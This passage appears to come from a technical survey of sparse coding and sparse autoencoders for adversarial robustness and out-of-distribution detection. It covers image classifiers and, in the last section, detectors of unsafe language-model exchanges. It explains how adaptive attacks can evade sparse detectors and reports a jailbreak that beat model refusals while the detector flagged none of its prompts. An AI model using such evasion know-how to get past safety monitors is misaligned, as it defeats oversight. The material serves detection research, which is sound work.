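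Such failures have misled many evaluations. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks that circumvented thirteen published defences, most of which had already undergone some adaptive testing. One of these defences was a sparse method designed to counter attacks that change a few pixels. It kept the largest frequency coefficients of an image, rebuilt the image from them and classified the result. Thaker and colleagues present their method mainly as a way to identify attacks, and their tests would need the same scrutiny before anyone relied on it as a defence.

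*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) places sparse principal component analysis, which builds each feature from a few pixels, in front of a network. The linear example above suggests why this can help. An ℓ∞ attack can change a feature by up to ε times the ℓ1 norm of its weights. If the weights have an ℓ2 norm of 1 and are spread evenly, their ℓ1 norm is 28 over 784 pixels and 7 over 49 pixels, so the attack can change the 49-pixel feature only a quarter as much.

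Adaptive attacks can also evade detection. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* recommends perturbations that give an input nearly the same internal features as a clean image of another class, because any statistic computed from those features will then look normal. In a sparse classifier the features are the code, so an attacker who can match the code of a clean image also matches its SCI and ℓ1 norm. The reconstruction error is harder to match because it also depends on the input, but the attacker can include it in the attack's objective.

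Newer detectors do well against attacks that are not designed to evade them. *USAD* (2026) tests a statistical detector at a controlled false-alarm rate, on dense perturbations and on sparse ones that change between 10 and 100 pixels. The detector's power, its probability of flagging an attack, was 1.000 in nearly all the sparse settings and slightly lower for the smallest ℓ1 perturbations. Power against a fixed attack is an upper limit on power against an attacker who also optimises to evade the detector.

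## Sparse autoencoders and out-of-distribution inputs

A neural network turns an image or a piece of text into activations, which are long lists of numbers that each layer computes from the layer before. SRC recognised birds far more accurately from activations than from hand-designed features. But damage to a few pixels changes almost every number in the activations, as it does with random projections, so a sparse error vector can no longer represent the damage. The patterns that make up the activations are also unknown in advance, so an algorithm has to learn the atoms.

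A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the atoms and a fast way to compute codes over them. Researchers have used SAEs mainly to interpret language models, where a single feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept. In 2026 several groups used them to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution from the training data.

### A dictionary with its own encoder

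For a vector of activations a, an SAE of the kind described in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes a code z and then a reconstruction â:

z = ReLU(Ea + b)

â = Dz + c

The columns of the decoder matrix D are the atoms, which usually far outnumber the entries of a. The encoder matrix E and the offsets b and c are also learned. Each entry of z is a feature, and ReLU sets negative features to zero. The SAE in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained on activations from the language model GPT-4o, has 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active for each token (a word or piece of a word).

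Training adjusts all the matrices and offsets over many activations. One common loss, given in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), is

‖a − â‖₂² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖₂

where dᵢ is atom i. Since no zᵢ is negative, the second term is an ℓ1 penalty on the code, weighted by the lengths of the atoms. The weights serve the same purpose as the limit on the size of the atoms in dictionary learning.

A top-k SAE drops the ℓ1 penalty. It keeps the k largest feature activations, sets the rest to zero, and minimises only ‖a − â‖₂². This fixes the sparsity in advance and avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes in every active feature. But a feature that never reaches the top k gets no training signal, so many top-k SAEs add a small auxiliary loss that trains these dead features to reconstruct what the active ones miss.

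SRC also minimises an ℓ1 norm, but its atoms are fixed and it solves a new optimisation problem for every input. An SAE is optimised once, during training, so coding a new vector of 768 activations over 7,680 features takes one multiplication by a matrix of about 5.9 million entries.

The encoder is faster than an ℓ1 solver but somewhat less accurate. Take three atoms, d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), and the input (1, 1, 0), which is d₁ + d₂. An ℓ1 solver that has to reproduce the input exactly returns (1, 1, 0), the only code that reproduces it. An encoder that uses the atoms themselves as its weights gets the features 1, 1 and 1.2, because d₃ overlaps with both other atoms. With k = 2 it keeps d₃ and one of the correct atoms, and the error has length about 1.0, compared with 1.4 for the input. Training can find better encoder weights, and with three atoms in three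 dimensions it could remove the error entirely. With many more atoms than dimensions, one matrix multiplication cannot find the best code for every input.

Training makes the encoder accurate only on activations similar to those it was trained on. An unfamiliar input can therefore have a large reconstruction error either because the dictionary lacks suitable atoms or because the encoder picks the wrong ones.

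The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) puts SCI, the earlier score based on how a code spreads over the classes, among methods that recognise unknown inputs by their dense codes. The top-k rule also removes density as evidence, because every code in a top-k SAE has at most k active features and their number hardly varies. A score must instead use which features are active, or how strongly.

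### Comparing a code with its class average

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained top-k SAEs on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Both were image classifiers already trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, a large collection of photographs, and their weights stayed frozen. They trained one SAE at each of four layers in both networks. The transformer's SAEs had 2,048 features, with 128 active at the two earlier layers and 384 at the two later ones.

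The detector then works as follows:

1. Encode every training image and store the mean code μ of each class at each layer.
2. For a new input, take the class that the classifier predicts.
3. At each layer, compute the cosine between the input's code z and that class's mean code, z·μ / (‖z‖₂‖μ‖₂).
4. Average the cosines over the layers, and flag the input as OOD if the average is below a threshold.

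After training, the detector uses neither the decoder nor the reconstruction error. An SAE's learned atoms have no class labels, so the mean codes link them to the classes. The detector stores only four mean codes per class, whereas a nearest-neighbour detector has to store and search a large set of training activations.

Karmacharya and colleagues first tested semantic shift, where the images show things outside the 1,000 classes. They used eight collections, including photographs of plants and animals, textures, handwritten digits and medical images from COVID-19 patients. The table gives averages over the eight and includes the baselines with the best AUROC and the best FPR95. FPR95 is the share of outliers missed when the detector accepts 95 per cent of normal inputs.

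| Classifier | Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | SAE codes | 92.4 | 26.4 |
| Vision transformer | Mahalanobis distance | 89.4 | 35.2 |
| Vision transformer | SHE | 88.9 | 33.9 |
| ResNet-50 | SAE codes | 89.6 | 30.5 |
| ResNet-50 | ViM | 89.3 | 29.3 |

The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance from an input's activations to the nearest class mean, allowing for how much the activations normally vary in each direction. SHE compares the activations with a stored pattern for the predicted class.

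On the transformer, the SAE codes improved on the Mahalanobis distance mostly for images that look least like ImageNet photographs. AUROC rose by 4.8 to 6.0 points on textures, digits, clothing and the medical images, but by only 0.4 to 1.3 points on the other four collections. SSB-Hard was the most difficult collection and remained hard for every detector, with an AUROC of 72.6 for the SAE codes.

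On ResNet-50, the SAE codes and ViM nearly tied, with ViM slightly better on FPR95. On SSB-Hard, the SAE codes reached 64.3, while a detector that uses the classifier's largest raw score reached 72.5. ViM combines the class scores with a form of reconstruction error, which is the length of what remains of an activation vector after it is reconstructed from the main directions of the training activations.

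A second group of tests covered covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the images change. The SAE codes again had the best average AUROC on both classifiers. One of the datasets, ImageNet-C, consists of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and similar corruption. A successful detection on ImageNet-C means flagging a damaged photograph of a known class, whereas SRC is meant to classify such a photograph correctly despite the damage.

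### What the earlier layers contribute

Karmacharya and colleagues compared their detector with a version that used only the last of the four layers. Adding the earlier layers raised AUROC on every dataset. The last layer was the most useful for NINCO, a collection of unfamiliar objects, and for ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renderings of known classes. Earlier layers were more useful for textures and for ImageNet-C. This is plausible because the later layers still represent a blurred dog as a dog, and the blur is detectable mainly in earlier layers, before the network discards it.

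Much of the gain from the earlier layers doesn't depend on sparse codes. The nearest-neighbour detector also improved with these layers, whether it used SAE codes or raw activations. Its relative gain was larger, although the SAE detector remained better overall. A variant of the Mahalanobis distance got worse in some cases. The number of features mattered little above about 1,024, and accuracy stopped improving once about 448 were active. These codes are not very sparse, since 384 of 2,048 features, almost one in five, are active at the later layers of the transformer.

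Karmacharya and colleagues also used GPT-5.5, a vision-language model, to describe what the images that most strongly activate each feature have in common, and then to judge whether the active features suited a test image. They tested 200 normal images and 200 from each kind of shift. The features suited the normal images more often, and the gap was widest in the later layers. These descriptions can help a person understand why an input looks unusual, but they aren't used to compute the detection score, and a detector could perform well with features that nobody can describe.

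### The shape of the code

*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) uses a single SAE on the transformer's final summary of the image, a vector of 768 numbers called the [CLS] token. The SAE has 7,680 features, of which 128 (under 2%) are active for each image. Training it on 1.28 million ImageNet images took about 17 minutes on one graphics card.

They call a class's mean code its activation profile. They found that outliers do not activate features at random. Images of plants and animals that the classifier misclassified as plant pots activated the features typical of plant pots and almost none of the features typical of rosehips, an unrelated class. But the activation was weaker than for real plant pots and spread more evenly across the features.

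Their score measures the difference in spread. It takes the 15 per cent of features with the largest means in the predicted class, 1,152 in all, and rescales both the class means and the input's features so that each set adds up to 1. Calling the rescaled values Q for the class and P for the input, the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

which is 0 when the two profiles have the same shape and grows as they diverge.

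An example with four features shows how this differs from the cosine. Let the class mean be (4, 3, 0, 0), with the first two features being typical.

| Input's code | Cosine | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0, 0, 2) | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 5, 5) | 0.07 | 0 |

Both scores accept the first input, which has the right pattern at half the strength, so neither reflects the weak overall activity that Oh and colleagues observed in outliers. The divergence also excludes all but the typical features, so it accepts the third input, whose activity is almost entirely in other features. This may rarely matter in practice, because the classifier would probably assign such an input to another class.

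As evidence that classes have distinct profiles, Oh and colleagues show that the typical features of different classes hardly overlap. They took the top 5 per cent of features for each class, or 384, but two random sets of that size would share only about 19 features, so chance alone would also produce little overlap. Their stronger evidence is that the few pairs of classes with similar profiles are themselves similar, such as Eskimo dogs and Siberian huskies.

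Over five OOD collections for ImageNet and another five for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average results were:

| Classifier and normal data | FPR95, divergence | FPR95, best baseline | AUROC, divergence | AUROC, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 40.96 | 43.40 | 87.26 | 87.60 |
| Swin, ImageNet | 43.59 | 43.91 | 86.03 | 86.73 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 45.39 | 40.22 | 87.16 | 88.47 |

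ViT-B/16 is the vision transformer that Karmacharya and colleagues also used, and Swin is another transformer. (For Swin, the main table of the paper gives different averages from its appendix. The scores on the individual collections agree with the appendix, which the table above follows.)

The divergence loses its lead in FPR95 on ViT-B/16 when compared with newer baselines. The paper's appendix lists results by collection for two improved versions of the Mahalanobis detector, MDS++ and RMDS++. Averaged over the five collections, MDS++ has an FPR95 of 39.5 and an AUROC of 88.7, and RMDS++ has 40.3 and 88.5, all slightly better than the divergence. The detector of Karmacharya and colleagues averages 38.8 and 88.9 on the same collections, about level with MDS++, which compares dense activations without an SAE. Detectors that use sparse codes are therefore competitive on images, but so far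 not clearly better than those that use dense activations.

The cosine was the best measure that Karmacharya and colleagues tried, but Oh and colleagues found it worse than the Euclidean distance and the divergence, with an FPR95 of 57.5 against 44.8 and 41.0. Sparsity is a likely reason for the difference. Only 128 of 7,680 features were active in Oh and colleagues' codes, so even a normal code can contain only a small part of its class's average profile, and the cosine varies more from one normal image to the next. Karmacharya and colleagues' codes were denser, and their averaging over four layers also smooths the score.

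Oh and colleagues also disagree with the older sparse methods. They avoid the ℓ1 penalty because under it an unfamiliar input could activate many features weakly, which they say would blur the distinction between normal inputs and outliers. In SCI, such a spread-out code is the evidence that the input is an outlier.

### When the reconstruction error is the signal

Both of these image detectors use reconstruction error only for training, although it is the usual detection signal for autoencoders. *Anomalous Communications Detection in IoT Networks Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2019) uses it to detect unusual traffic between connected devices. The network learns to reconstruct normal traffic with only a small share of its hidden units active, and a large error then marks traffic as unusual.

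*An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) describes an autoencoder that was trained on 60,000 handwritten digits and then given 10,000 new digits and one picture of a shoe. The shoe had the largest reconstruction error. An ambiguous digit, either a 4 or an unfinished 9, also had a large error, so a strict threshold would reject some real digits. The method depends on the autoencoder being limited in some way, because one that learned to copy any input would have zero error on all of them.

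An autoencoder may reconstruct outliers well even if it cannot copy every input. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021) calls this outlier reconstruction and demonstrates it with an autoencoder trained on digits. The network failed to reconstruct an image of a shirt, so it had not learned to copy its input, but it did reconstruct other images that were not digits.

Suppose a linear autoencoder has a single hidden unit, and all its training points lie on a line between (0, 0) and (1, 1). It learns to project every input onto the line through those points. The point (1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5, so the detector can flag it. But (100, 100) lies on the line, so its error is zero even though it is far from all the training data. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) extends this argument from principal component analysis to linear and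 then nonlinear autoencoders, and points out that an attacker could deliberately look for regions where this happens. A network with ReLU units is linear within each of its regions, and the outermost regions extend infinitely, so it can also reconstruct points far from the training data accurately along some directions.

The underlying cause is the training loss, which lowers the error on normal data but contains nothing that raises it elsewhere. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) states that ideally the error should be higher wherever the training data are less dense. Normalised autoencoders aim for this by turning the error into a probability distribution, in which a lower error means a higher probability. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, training can make normal data more probable only by making other inputs less probable, which means raising their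 error.

An SAE can also reconstruct an outlier with little error. It limits how many features an input may use, but not which ones appear together or how large they are, so a strange mixture of ordinary features can have a small error. Any input with enough active features will also have a small error, just as a large dictionary of digits can reproduce almost any small image.

### A test on a simulated spacecraft

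Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compared an ordinary autoencoder with seven other detectors in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to control something. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights of a simulated lander, then ran 20 flights with each of nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors, a stuck engine and delayed readings. Some detectors' scores drift upwards during any flight, so the AUROC compares each score after the fault with the score from a normal flight at the same time step.

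| Detector | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 |
| Statistics of recent time steps | 0.839 |
| Density estimate | 0.730 |
| Disagreement between several models | 0.720 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 |
| Divergence from similar flights | 0.539 |
| Accumulated deviation | 0.495 |

The autoencoder came fifth and was not the best detector for any kind of fault. With its threshold set to catch 95 per cent of the faulty steps, it also flagged 3 per cent of the normal steps for the easiest fault and 95 per cent for the hardest.

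Mittag and colleagues warn against reading the autoencoder's error as a probability, and they say its main limitation is that it can rebuild some OOD inputs too well. Their results are consistent with this limitation but do not prove it, because they did not measure how well the autoencoder rebuilt each faulty input. Some faults also produce readings that each look normal. A delayed reading is a state the lander was really in a few steps earlier, so a detector has to compare it with the actions or with other readings to notice the fault. The best detector for delayed readings, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, scored only 0.697.

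### Rebuilding only from stored patterns

*Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (2019) describes a memory-augmented autoencoder, which stores patterns learned from normal data. The encoder turns an input into a query, the network uses it to find the few most similar patterns in memory, and the decoder reconstructs the input only from a mixture of them. The reconstruction of an abnormal input therefore resembles normal data, so the reconstruction error should be large.

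The mixture weights in such a lookup are normally nonnegative and add up to 1, so the result lies in the convex hull of the memory items, the set of all their weighted averages. Suppose the memory for the earlier line of training points holds (0, 0) and (1, 1). The closest point to (100, 100) that the network can produce is (1, 1), and the squared error is 19,602 instead of zero. SRC and SAEs don't limit the size of the coefficients, so they would not flag the point as an outlier.

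Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) aim for this geometry directly in *Memory Augmented Generative Adversarial Networks for Anomaly Detection*. In their method, the codes of most normal inputs lie inside the convex hull of the memory, and the codes of abnormal inputs lie outside it. They report significantly better detection than earlier methods on 20 tasks built from MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

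The restriction works like the short list of allowed combinations in the fast video detector from 2013. Like the memories in video detectors, it can also raise the error on normal inputs.

### Codes against errors in language models

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tested two scores for detecting unsafe exchanges with a language model without training on unsafe examples. One score came from the code and the other from the reconstruction error, and both were tested on the same data. For each of six models, they trained an SAE on about 206,000 activations from safe exchanges, recorded at the last token of the model's response. Each SAE had 16,384 features and an ℓ1 penalty. The unsafe test data were requests for harmful content, toxic language, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

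They first sort the safe codes into 50 to 200 clusters. The members of one cluster vary in only a few directions, much as photographs of one face do. For the model LLaMA3-8B, 22 directions cover 90 per cent of the variation in a typical cluster, compared with 72 for all the codes together. A new input goes to the cluster with the nearest centre, and one of two scores follows:

- **Distance between codes.** The detector keeps only the features that are most often active in safe data, between 25 and 400 of them, and adds up the absolute differences between the input's features and the cluster's mean.
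- **Reconstruction error.** For each cluster, the method learns which features the decoder may use and, for most models, small adjustments to the encoder and decoder. The score is the size of the error that remains.

The second score resembles the memory methods in that an unsafe input is represented using only the features needed for its safe neighbours. The table averages the results over the five larger models and, for comparison, includes two detectors without the clusters.

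| Score | AUROC | Unsafe inputs caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between codes | 0.904 | 47% |
| Reconstruction error | 0.909 | 62% |
| Gaussian mixture on raw activations | 0.903 | 61% |
| Linear classifier trained on unsafe examples | 0.986 | 94% |

The two SAE scores did equally well by AUROC. The distance was better on two models, the reconstruction error was better on two others, and they tied on the fifth. At a threshold strict enough for practical use, the reconstruction error caught clearly more unsafe inputs on average. But a Gaussian mixture fitted to the raw activations did almost as well, so the SAE was not essential.

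Limiting the features helped mostly on the two largest models, where it raised the AUROC of the distance score by 0.119 and 0.090. On the other three, it changed the AUROC by at most 0.010. Surprisingly, choosing the most frequent features separately for each cluster was much worse than choosing one set for all clusters, with an average AUROC of 0.790.

Within a cluster, safe and unsafe inputs activated nearly the same features, with a median overlap of at least 94 per cent on every model. The two kinds of input differed in how strongly those features were active. The image detectors' scores, by contrast, ignore overall strength. The high overlap is partly due to the method, because Chen and colleagues measured it only among the most often active features, and an unusual input might differ in the rare ones.

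Chen and colleagues also needed unsafe data to choose the number of clusters and features, because they made the choice by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. The choice can matter a great deal. For Ministral-8B, the distance score had an AUROC of 0.914 with 50 clusters but 0.767 with 25 and 0.768 with 100.

A more serious problem is that both scores measure unfamiliarity rather than danger. When Chen and colleagues added harmless text from two sources absent from the training data and counted it as safe, the AUROC of the distance score fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model. The AUROC of the reconstruction error fell to between 0.31 and 0.48, worse than guessing on all six models, so it tended to rank unfamiliar harmless text as more suspicious than unsafe text. On the smallest model, the distance score flagged 92 per cent of the unfamiliar harmless text.

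They could correct this with a few labels. Unsafe text and unfamiliar harmless text fall into different clusters, so rescaling the scores within each cluster distinguishes the two. With 1 per cent of each kind of text labelled, the AUROC of both scores rose to 0.96–0.99. An ordinary supervised classifier reached 0.95–0.98 in the same test, so the sparse method then had only a small advantage, and it now needed unsafe examples too.

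Chen and colleagues also tried a jailbreak attack that adjusts its prompt to each model. It succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to LLaMA3-8B and 47 of 50 to the smallest model, and the distance score flagged none of them. The attack optimised its prompts only to overcome the model's refusals, not to evade the detector.
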